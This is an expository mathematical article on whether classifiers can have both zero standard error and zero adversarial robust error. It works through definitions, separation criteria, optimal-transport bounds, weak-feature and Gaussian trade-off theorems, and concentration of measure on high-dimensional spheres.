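# Theoretical limits on combining adversarial robustness with zero standard error

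## Standard error, robust error and when both can be zero

A classifier is a function that assigns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", to every possible input. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier labels wrongly and that lies within a small distance of an ordinary input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the wide interest in such examples to Szegedy and colleagues, who found pairs of images that look the same to people but that a neural network labels differently. Researchers have since trained networks to resist small changes, but this usually makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, contrasts 71% accuracy under attack with more than 99% without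 an attacker.

The gap raises the mathematical question of whether, for a given kind of data, any classifier, however it is trained, can make no mistakes on either ordinary inputs or slightly changed ones. Some researchers argue that the data can make these two aims conflict, and others that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes adversarial examples unavoidable. A third group holds that both aims are achievable when the classes are far enough apart. A fourth agrees but argues that such classifiers are hard to learn or represent. Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

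### The two errors

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and $y$ is its label. The pair comes from a data distribution, which fixes how likely each combination of input and label is. The standard error of a classifier $f$ (also "clean error") is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed input:

$$\text{standard error}(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y].$$

A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard error for a distribution, and this error is called the Bayes error. The Bayes error is zero when the input determines the label, for example when the classes occupy separate regions of space. If the same input can occur with either label, the Bayes error is positive.

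Defining a small change requires a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality* that most work uses one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and changing every one of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with $\ell_\infty$ size 0.031 but $\ell_2$ size 1.74.

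The robust error at radius $r$ is the probability that some perturbation of size at most $r$ makes the classifier give a label other than the true label of the original input:

$$\text{robust error}_r(f) = \Pr[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r \text{ and } f(x') \neq y].$$

The perturbation of size zero counts too, so the robust error is never smaller than the standard error, and at $r=0$ the two coincide. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the training method TRADES, split the robust error into two parts:

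$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier $f$ labels an input $x$ correctly but gives a different label to some $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$. The robust error is the sum of the standard error and the boundary error. An input that $f$ mislabels counts towards the robust error without any perturbation, and an input that $f$ labels correctly counts exactly when some point within distance $r$ gets a different label. These cases are disjoint, so their probabilities add.

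Zhang and colleagues illustrate the identity with a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width $r$ that alternate between the two labels. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has zero standard error, but every point lies within $r$ of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has no boundary, so its robust error equals its standard error of 50%.

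When a classifier has zero standard error, only the boundary term in the identity remains. The classifier is also robust if and only if its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is more than $r$ away from all inputs except a set with probability zero.

### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

The robust error judges a perturbed input by the label of the point it came from. That is a choice, and the literature contains two others. Suppose that every point $x$ has one true label $c(x)$, and that an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what they compare the prediction $f(x')$ with:

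- Changed prediction: $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The true label plays no part.
- Wrong by the new point's true label: $f(x') \neq c(x')$. The attacker has pushed the input into the region where the classifier errs, hence the name "error region".
- Wrong by the original label: $f(x') \neq c(x)$. Diochnos and colleagues call this the "corrupted instance" definition, since the task is to recover the label of an input of which the classifier sees only a corrupted version.

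Under the error-region definition, an adversarial example is a point $x'$ within the allowed radius of an input where $f(x') \neq c(x')$. A classifier that agrees with $c$ everywhere therefore has no adversarial examples, however large the radius, and results that use this definition constrain only classifiers that make some mistakes. Zero standard error is a weaker condition than agreement everywhere, because it guarantees agreement with $c$ only where the data lie. An attacker can move an input to a point where data never occur, and if $c$ assigns a label there, a classifier with zero standard error may still get it wrong.

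A perfect classifier can fail to be robust when robustness requires every point within $r$ of $x$ to get the same label as $x$. For example, if $x$ is a cat, $x'$ is a dog and the two are within $r$ of each other, a classifier that labels both correctly counts as non-robust at $x$.

All three definitions agree when the classifier is accurate and the radius is so small that perturbations never change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this roughly the situation in practice. Otherwise the definitions can diverge widely, as Diochnos and colleagues show with a simple learning problem. The inputs are strings of random bits, and a rule (a "monotone conjunction") labels a string positive when certain chosen bits are all 1. If the true rule uses 2 bits and the learned rule uses those 2 and 18 more, then by their formulas an attacker must flip 10 bits on average to change the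 learned rule's prediction, and needs as many as 20 to be sure of a label that is wrong for the original string. Yet 3 flips are always enough to reach a string on which the two rules disagree. The learned rule therefore looks robust by the first and third definitions but is fragile by the error-region definition, which Diochnos and colleagues prefer.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an illusion produced by the definition of adversarial risk. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that when the reference is a Bayes classifier, any classifier that minimises the standard error plus a multiple of this adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier, and so has the lowest possible standard error. They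 also prove that the usual definition leads to the same conclusion under a margin condition, which requires that the Bayes classifier's label not change within the perturbation radius of any data point, apart from a set of probability zero.

The theorem is correct, but it shows less than the word "illusion" suggests. The new-point definitions need a true label at every point an attacker can reach, including points where no data occur, and it is hard to say what the true label is halfway between a cat and a dog. The original-label definition needs only the labels in the data, but it counts as an error the classifier's change of label even when a perturbation really has turned one thing into another. The choice of definition hardly matters for small radii, but when classes lie close together it determines whether robustness and accuracy conflict. Most of the theory on that conflict uses the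 original label, as does the robust error above. Without further qualification, "adversarial example" refers to the original-label definition.

### The criterion

Whether both errors can be zero depends on the distance between the classes. The support of a class is the smallest closed set that has probability 1 under that class, so every ball around a point in the support has positive probability.

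Suppose that any two support points of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, and let $f$ give each point the label of the class whose support is nearest. Move a point $x$ in the support of class A by at most $r$ to $x'$. Then $x'$ is at most $r$ from the support of A and, by the triangle inequality, more than $2r - r = r$ from any other support, so $f(x')$ is still A. This holds for every data point and every permitted perturbation, so the robust error and the standard error are both zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) builds an explicit classifier from such distances and measures the gaps between classes in image datasets.

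Suppose instead that a point $a$ in the support of class A and a point $b$ in the support of class B are less than $2r$ apart. Their midpoint $m$ is at a distance $s < r$ from each. If a classifier does not label $m$ as A, an attacker can cause an error on any class A point within $r - s$ of $a$ by moving it to $m$, which is less than $r$ away. Such points have positive probability under class A because $a$ is in its support. If the classifier labels $m$ as A, the same argument applies around $b$. Either way, the robust error is at least the smaller of two positive numbers that don't depend on the classifier, so it can't be zero.

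When the classes are exactly $2r$ apart, whether robust error can be zero depends on how much probability lies on the points at that distance. Suppose half of the data is at the single point 0 with label A and the other half is at $2r$ with label B. Both points can be perturbed to $r$, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. If the classes are instead spread evenly over two intervals with a gap of exactly $2r$, only the two facing endpoints can be perturbed to a common point. Those endpoints have probability zero, so a threshold in the middle of the gap has zero robust error. Yang and colleagues call data $r$-separated when classes are *at least* $2r$ apart and state their existence theorem for that case, but the inequalities in the proof allow a tie at the midpoint. The theorem holds if the gap is strictly larger than $2r$, or if perturbations must be strictly smaller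 than $r$.

The midpoint argument also applies to attacks that aren't defined by a norm. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, let the attacker replace each input with anything in a given set of alternatives. They call two inputs of different classes "adversarially indistinguishable" when their sets overlap, because the attacker can then replace both with the same input, and any classifier will be right about at most one of them.

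Counting such pairs turns the yes-or-no criterion into an exact number. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a short proof of the formula, which Bhagoji and colleagues had found in a slightly different form. Take two equally frequent classes and match the probability of one, piece by piece, with the probability of the other. A matched pair costs 1 if its members are more than $2r$ apart and 0 otherwise. If $D_r$ is the lowest average cost that any matching achieves, then

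$$\text{least robust error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - D_r).$$

The quantity $1 - D_r$ is the largest share of each class that can be matched with points of the other class within distance $2r$. Every classifier has a robust error on at least one point in each matched pair, so its total robust error is at least $(1 - D_r)/2$. The harder part of the theorem is showing that some classifier attains this bound or comes arbitrarily close to it.

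### A limit without a trade-off

Let class A be uniform on the interval $[0, 1]$ and class B uniform on $[1.2, 2.2]$, each with half of the data. At radius $r = 0.05$, the gap of 0.2 between the classes is larger than the critical distance $2r = 0.1$, so a threshold at 1.1 has zero standard error and zero robust error.

At radius 0.15 the critical distance is 0.3, which is larger than the gap. Every point $x$ between 0.9 and 1 now has a partner $x + 0.3$ in class B, and the attacker can reach their midpoint from both. These pairs take up 10% of each class. No point of A below 0.9 is within 0.3 of class B, so no matching can pair more points, and the lowest possible robust error is half of 10%, or 5%. The threshold at 1.1 achieves this and still has zero standard error. Under attack, it fails on points of A between 0.95 and 1 and points of B between 1.2 and 1.25, which make up 5% of each class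 and so 5% of the data.

Robustness is limited here because no classifier has a robust error below 5%. But there is no trade-off, because one classifier minimises both standard and robust error. A trade-off exists only when no single classifier minimises both.

Limits of this kind also occur when the classes overlap. Pydi and Jog analyze two equally frequent classes with Gaussian distributions of the same standard deviation. When $r$ is less than half the distance between the means, the threshold halfway between them minimizes both errors. With means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest standard error is 2.3%, and the lowest robust error at radius 1 is 15.9%. When $r$ is more than half the distance between the means, the halfway threshold has a robust error above 50%, so a classifier that gives every input the same label does better.

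### A trade-off with zero Bayes error

A trade-off can arise even when the labels are noiseless and the classes do not overlap. Let the radius be 0.2, and let each class again have half of the data. Class A is uniform on $[-1, -0.1]$ and $[0.1, 1]$. Class B has 99% of its probability on $[5, 6]$ and 1% on $[-0.01, 0.01]$, which lies in the gap between A's two intervals. The supports do not touch, so the Bayes error is zero.

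A classifier that keeps the island, with label B there and on everything above 3, has zero standard error. Its robust error has two sources:

- Points of A within 0.2 of the island lie between 0.1 and 0.21 on either side of zero. Their total length is 0.22 out of the 1.8 that A covers, or 12.2% of class A and 6.11% of all data.
- Every island point can move 0.2 to the side and land where the label is A. The island is 1% of class B, or 0.5% of all data.

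The sum is 6.61%. Every classifier with zero standard error has at least this much, because it must label the island B and the surrounding data A. A classifier that labels everything below 3 as A mislabels only the 0.5% of the data on the island, with or without an attacker.

| Classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error at $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the island | 0% | 6.61% | 6.61% |
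| Erases the island | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

The least possible robust error is also 0.5%, since all of the island can be matched with points in A within the critical distance of 0.4. So the classifier that is best without an attacker has a robust error about thirteen times the minimum. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explicitly warns against confusing the least possible robust error with the robust error of the ordinary Bayes classifier.

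For the same data, whether both errors can be zero depends on the radius $r$. The island is 0.09 away from A, so both can be zero up to $r = 0.045$. Between 0.045 and 0.09, robust error cannot be zero, but there is no trade-off with standard error. A classifier can protect all of A and still label the unperturbed island correctly by giving label B to the points closer to zero than $0.1 - r$. Some or all of the island is then open to attack, but no classifier that protects all of A could prevent that. Beyond 0.09 this compromise fails, because any region that covers the island is within reach of A.

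Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same choice as "erase or retain" and use it to prove lower bounds for much broader families of distributions. Where the more likely label switches back and forth over a short interval, a classifier can erase the switch by assigning one label throughout, which increases standard error, or retain it, which leaves inputs near the boundary open to attack. On the line, regions no wider than $2r$ can always be erased without increasing robust error. Frank proves that for classes with densities there is always an adversarial Bayes classifier (one with the least possible robust error) whose regions are all wider than $2r$. This is because every point in a narrower region is within $r$ of an edge, so an attack can move any input in it to the other side.

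The conflict in the island example disappears under the definition of Suggala and colleagues. If the true label is B on the island and A around it, moving a point of A onto the island changes its true label, so predicting B there no longer counts as an error. This definition is appropriate if the perturbation really turns the input into a member of B, but not if it only disguises a member of A.

An adversarial Bayes classifier need not be unique, which makes it easy to overstate the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Frank gives an example with inputs uniform on $[-1, 1]$, where the positive label has probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. At radius 0.2, every threshold between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ has the minimum robust error of 40%. The threshold at zero is also the Bayes classifier, with a standard error of 25%, while the threshold at 0.2 has a standard error of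 30%. Someone who trained for robustness alone and arrived at 0.2 would lose five percentage points of accuracy and might blame a trade-off, even though the threshold at zero minimizes both errors.

Even where the trade-off is real, the choice among adversarial Bayes classifiers can change its size. Another of Frank's examples has a middle class with 10% of the data on $[-1/4, 1/4]$ and the other class on both sides of it, out to $-1$ and $1$. At radius 1/8 one may erase the middle class entirely or keep the half of it nearest to zero. Both options have a robust error of 10%, but the first has a standard error of 10% and the second only 5%. (Frank prints a saving of nearly 1/5, which cannot be right when the middle class carries only a tenth of the data.)

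## The case that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself

The serious case for a conflict starts from a more ordinary situation than the island example, which can seem contrived because its trade-off comes from a small fraction of awkwardly placed data. Data often contain many weak clues to the label, each barely better than a coin toss, that together predict it almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can reverse all of them at once. Because the clues hold on new data as well as on the training data, a classifier needs them to reach the lowest standard error, but relying on them makes it fragile. If real data are like this, no training method, amount of data or size of network will remove the conflict.

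### Many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their distribution the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ features:

- The strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, where $p \ge 1/2$.
- The $d$ weak features are independent Gaussians with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

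With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone matches the label 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ (an $\ell_\infty$ radius) can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features now have exactly the distribution of the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn $+1$ into $-1$.

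The theorem says that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

at any $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$ or more. For the proof, let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the distributions of the weak features under the two labels. For an arbitrary classifier, let $q_{st}$ be the probability that it predicts $+1$ when the strong feature has sign $s$ and the weak features come from $G_t$.

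Without an attacker, the weak features of a positive input come from $G_+$, and the strong feature is $+1$ with probability $p$. The classifier therefore errs on positive inputs with probability $p(1-q_{++}) + (1-p)(1-q_{-+})$. On negative inputs it errs with probability $p\,q_{--} + (1-p)\,q_{+-}$. Averaging the two gives

$$\text{standard error} = \tfrac12\big[p\,a + (1-p)\,b\big], \qquad a = 1 - q_{++} + q_{--}, \quad b = 1 - q_{-+} + q_{+-}.$$

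Here $a$ represents the mistakes on inputs whose strong and weak features agree, and $b$ the mistakes on inputs where they disagree.

The attack swaps $G_+$ and $G_-$. A positive input now gets the right label with probability $p\,q_{+-} + (1-p)\,q_{--}$, and a negative one with probability $p(1-q_{-+}) + (1-p)(1-q_{++})$. The average is

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \tfrac12\big[(1-p)\,a + p\,b\big].$$

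The accuracy under attack has the same $a$ and $b$ as the standard error, with their weights exchanged. The exchange multiplies the weight of $b$ by $p/(1-p)$ and the weight of $a$ by $(1-p)/p$, which is no larger than the first factor because $p \ge 1/2$. Since $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative, the accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error, and hence at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. Robust accuracy is measured against the most damaging perturbation available to the attacker, so it cannot be higher than the accuracy under this particular one.

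The conflict arises for inputs with a positive strong feature and weak features that look negative. Without an attacker, such an input is a negative example with a misleading strong feature, which describes 5% of negatives. Under attack, it is usually a positive example whose weak features the attacker has reversed, which describes 95% of positives. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, and they need opposite labels, so classifying more of the rare case correctly means misclassifying nineteen times as much of the common one.

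With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. No classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy, because with standard error $s$, robust accuracy is at most $19s$ and at most $1-s$, and these limits are equal at $s = 5\%$. The classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves 95% on both measures.

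The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, because the proof uses the classifier only through four probabilities. Nakkiran's explanation of trade-offs, that the classifiers in use are too simple, therefore cannot account for this one. Linearity matters only in a separate theorem, from the same paper as the main theorem, about support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. On this distribution, with $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p \le 0.975$, ordinary training produces a support vector machine with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while training against the attack makes both accuracies $p$. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, also read the main theorem as applying to every predictor, even with unlimited data.

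The classes overlap in this example because any values of the strong and weak features can occur with either label, so the standard error can be near zero but not zero. For the numbers above, the Bayes classifier, which combines the strong feature with the average of the weak ones, has a standard error of about 0.05%. The theorem limits its robust accuracy to about 1%.

The conflict does not require the classes to overlap. If we discard the 0.13% of the data in which the weak features average to the wrong sign, the averaging classifier has zero standard error. The attack still gives the weak features of a positive input almost the same distribution as those of a negative one, with the probability of any event differing by at most 0.27 percentage points. A classifier with zero standard error must label the real negatives "negative", so it is right on at most 0.27% of the attacked positives,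 and the same holds with the labels reversed. The example does require the classes to be close together, and after the cut they still touch along the surface where the weak features average to zero.

One objection is that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict in real images. Tsipras and colleagues concede that they constructed their example so that no classifier could achieve both. They reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. They also trained linear classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Adding weaker pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.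 This is good evidence that real images contain weak features of the kind in the theorem. It does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these digits, because a non-linear classifier might use the same pixels and still withstand the attack.

### How much error the attacker can force

The theorem limits robust accuracy for a given standard accuracy. The matching formula of Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog instead gives the robust error that no classifier can avoid. This error is half the largest share of each class that can be matched with points of the other class at most $2r$ away. It is easiest to see why some classifier does no worse than this when there are finitely many points.

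Suppose the data consist of $n$ equally likely points of each class, and draw a line between any two points of opposite classes that are at most $2r$ apart. A classifier can be robustly correct on a whole set of points if no line joins two of them, because the balls of radius $r$ around the positive points then don't overlap the balls around the negative ones, and the classifier can give each ball the label of its center. The best classifier therefore fails on the smallest set of points that includes an endpoint of every line. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the size of this set equals the largest number $m$ of lines that share no endpoints. Each point has probability $1/2n$, so the least robust error is $m/2n$.

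In the weak-feature distribution, shifting every weak feature by $2\eta$ turns $G_+$ into $G_-$, so two points of opposite classes can be matched at radius $\eta$ if their strong features are equal. The strong feature is $+1$ for 95% of positives but only 5% of negatives, so 5% of each class can be matched at $+1$ and another 5% at $-1$. In total, 10% of each class can be matched, which makes the lowest possible robust error 5% for every radius from $\eta$ up to 1.

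So the data alone account for only 5% robust error here. Accurate classifiers fail almost completely under attack because lowering the standard error from 5% to 0.05% requires answers that the attacker can exploit.

The matching formula assumes equally frequent classes. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends it to unequal frequencies and also interprets it in terms of an attacker who moves the points of each class by at most $r$ to make the two classes as hard as possible to tell apart. The lowest possible robust error is the Bayes error for the two resulting distributions. In the weak-feature example, a radius of $\eta$ is enough to give every weak feature mean zero under both labels. Only the strong feature then carries information, and it is wrong 5% of the time.

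### Unequal class frequencies

The weak-feature distribution was built to make accuracy and robustness conflict. Gaussian classes are a more neutral test, and they show that the conflict can also arise under ordinary conditions.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, independent features of variance 1, and $\ell_2$ perturbations of size up to $r < \|\mu\|_2$. A fraction $\pi$ of the data is in the positive class. When $\pi = 1/2$, the boundary halfway between the means minimises both the standard error and the robust error, as Pydi and Jog also found. For any other $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, no classifier minimises both.

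It is enough to work on the line through the two means. Among all regions with the same probability under the positive class, a half-line gains the least probability when it expands by $r$ (the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality). We can therefore replace the region that any classifier labels negative with a half-line of equal probability under the positive class, and the region it labels positive with a half-line of equal probability under the negative class. A threshold is the best test between two such Gaussians (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), so the two half-lines cover the whole line. Trimming any overlap leaves a threshold classifier. None of these steps raises the standard error or the robust error, so a threshold can match or beat any classifier on both.

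Finding the best threshold is then easy. The worst attack on a threshold moves every positive point down by $r$ and every negative point up by $r$. That gives an ordinary classification problem with means $\pm(\|\mu\|_2 - r)$, whose best threshold is

$$c_r = \frac{1}{2(\|\mu\|_2 - r)}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When the classes are equally frequent, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at zero for every radius. Otherwise, the threshold moves further towards the rarer class as $r$ grows. A larger radius leaves less distance between the classes, so a point's position is weaker evidence of its class and the class frequencies matter more.

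Suppose the means are $+2$ and $-2$, 10% of the data is positive, and the attack radius is 1. The log of the ratio of negatives to positives is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so the best threshold is $2.20/4 \approx 0.55$ without an attacker and $2.20/2 \approx 1.10$ with one.

| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error at $r = 1$ | Positives missed, no attack | Positives missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
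| 0.55 | 1.2% | 8.7% | 7% | 33% |
| 1.10 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 18% | 54% |

The overall differences are modest, but all of the harm falls on the rare class. The robust threshold misses more than twice as many positives on ordinary inputs. Under attack it misses more than half of the positives, because protecting the much larger negative class reduces the total error more. Few people would prefer that threshold in medical screening, where the rare class is usually the one that matters. Part of the trade-off depends on the choice to count all mistakes equally in the robust error.

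With three classes, optimizing for robustness can mean never predicting one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place Gaussians at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$ with frequencies of 35%, 30% and 35%. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but they show a case in which a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error. The best robust classifier can also change abruptly when the parameters change slightly, which doesn't happen with two classes. This is the same "erase or retain" choice, but with smooth, overlapping classes instead of an island.

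More complicated classifiers do not help in the two-class problem. Dobriban and colleagues study one-dimensional data and classifiers whose decision regions are made of intervals, with conditions on the intervals' endpoints and widths. They prove that such a classifier can have a robust error near the ordinary Bayes error only if its decision regions are close to half-lines.

### A mismatch between the data and the attack

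Even when classes are equally frequent, accuracy and robustness can conflict if the perturbation set and the data's spread have different shapes. Bhagoji and colleagues study two equally frequent Gaussian classes with any shared covariance and any convex, symmetric set of perturbations. If that set has the same shape as the data's spread, one classifier is best at every perturbation radius. Otherwise, the best classifier generally changes with the radius.

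An $\ell_\infty$ attack on independent features of variance 1 is such a mismatch, because the data spread equally in all directions, like a ball, while the permitted perturbations form a cube. The attacker's best move is to shift the mean of every feature toward zero by $r$, stopping at zero. Features with means below $r$ therefore become useless, however many there are.

Suppose that one feature has mean $2y$ and a hundred others have mean $0.3y$, and let $r = 0.3$. The Bayes classifier, which weights each feature by its mean, has a standard error of 0.016% but a robust error of 17%. The attack can shift the means of all hundred weak features to zero, so the best robust classifier uses only the strong feature, with a robust error of 4.5% and a standard error of 2.3%. This is the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found, but here it arises without a specially designed strong feature.

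Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, the mismatch comes from unequal variances. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies this case. A linear transformer is a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that is easier to analyse. The network receives labelled, unperturbed examples from two equally frequent Gaussian classes, followed by a perturbed input to classify. The classes are rotated at random from task to task, so the network must infer their orientation from the examples.

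With enough layers and unlimited tasks and examples, the adversarially trained network reaches the lowest robust error on every task. Kumano proves that its standard error still exceeds the Bayes error by a fixed positive amount unless the radius is zero or the vector $\mu$ between the centre and a class mean lies in a single eigenspace of the covariance matrix, which means that the data have the same variance in all the directions that contribute to $\mu$. Kumano also proves that, outside these two cases, standard training does not reach the lowest robust error. Since the Bayes classifier is essentially unique for such data, no classifier can minimise both errors, so the loss of accuracy comes from the data and not the network.

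The formula for the weights explains the condition. If feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i y$ and variance $\lambda_i$, and the features are independent, the Bayes classifier gives it the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The best robust classifier gives it

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the radius. If all the relevant variances are equal, $\tau$ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the boundary does not move. If they differ, $\tau$ shrinks the weights of low-variance features the most. Those features are reliable because they vary so little, but a small perturbation is large compared with their spread.

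A two-feature example shows the conflict. One feature has mean $2y$ and variance 1, and the other has mean $0.3y$ and variance 0.01. The Bayes classifier weights the feature with the smaller mean fifteen times as heavily as the other and has a standard error of 0.016%, but its robust error at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is 71%, worse than guessing. The best robust classifier at this radius has $\tau \approx 0.26$ and gives the feature with the smaller mean less weight than the other. Its robust error is 5.5%, and its standard error is 1.4%.

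Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks. For Tiny ImageNet classes, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. For Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between training runs. The direction of these changes agrees with the theorem, but image classes are not Gaussian, and the experiment does not isolate unequal variance as the cause.

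### When no accurate predictor is smooth

These examples share a pattern, and Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, states it as a general condition: if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, robustness costs accuracy. For a classifier, "smooth" means that the predicted label seldom changes near the data. Let $S_r(f)$ be the probability that the label given by $f$ changes somewhere within distance $r$ of an input. Bahmani proves that

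$$\text{standard error}(f) + \text{robust error}_r(f) \ge S_r(f).$$

If $f$ gives different labels to $x$ and to a nearby $x'$, the two labels cannot both be the true label of $x$, so at least one is an error. For classification, this argument proves slightly more than Bahmani's inequality. The attacker may choose either point, so the robust error alone is at least $S_r(f)$. The robust error is also at most the standard error plus $S_r(f)$, because the boundary error is at most $S_r(f)$. An accurate classifier is therefore robust exactly when it is smooth, meaning that $S_r(f)$ is small.

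That makes the condition close to a restatement of robustness. The hard part is showing that a given distribution has no accurate classifier of this kind, which Tsipras and colleagues did for the weak-feature distribution.

Bahmani's approach yields more in regression, where the predictor outputs a number and the error is half the squared distance from the true value. The standard and adversarial errors then add up to at least one sixth of the average squared change that an attacker can cause in the prediction. Bahmani also derives a necessary condition for having both accuracy and robustness, based on how much each predictor's output varies across the data relative to how much an attacker can change it at a typical input. A predictor must vary strongly to track labels that vary strongly, so if every predictor in a family that varies this much is also easy to change, no predictor in the family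 can be both accurate and robust.

In linear regression, the condition becomes a threshold on the perturbation size. Let $y = \theta \cdot x$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with uncorrelated features of variance 1. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $r$ can change the prediction $\theta \cdot x$ by up to $r\|\theta\|_2$. Once $r$ is much larger than $\sigma/\|\theta\|_2$, an attacker can change the prediction by far more than the noise changes $y$. Only a less accurate predictor can limit this effect, unless the noise was already large compared with the signal.

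An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change the prediction by $r$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If the signal is spread evenly over $d$ features, this is $r\sqrt d\,\|\theta\|_2$, and the tolerable radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. If a single feature carries the whole signal, the change is only $r\|\theta\|_2$, and adding irrelevant features gives the attacker nothing. (Bahmani states the $1/\sqrt d$ threshold without this distinction, but the ratio behind it, $\|\theta\|_2^2/\|\theta\|_1^2$, has a largest value of 1, not $1/d$.)

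## The case that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The geometric argument assumes almost nothing about the labels, whereas the conflicts described so far depend on which features carry the label. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not extremely small, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, nearly every input lies close to a mistake.

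### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The unit sphere in $d$ dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squared coordinates of any point on it add up to 1, so they average $1/d$, and a typical coordinate of a random point has size about $1/\sqrt d$. In 500 dimensions, that is about 0.045. Whichever direction we call north, almost every point on the sphere lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator.

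Now take the southern half of the sphere and add every point within distance $r$ of it, measured along the surface. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, $r = 0.1$ raises the share covered from 50% to 55%. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a classical bound for $d$ dimensions, by which the enlarged half covers at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(d-1)r^2/2}.$$

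In 500 dimensions this is 94.8% for $r = 0.1$ and 99.997% for $r = 0.2$. Two random points on the same sphere are typically about 1.57 apart, a quarter of the way around it.

The bound holds for other shapes too. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, if a set covers at least half of the sphere, its expansion by $r$ covers at least as much as the expansion of a half-sphere by $r$.

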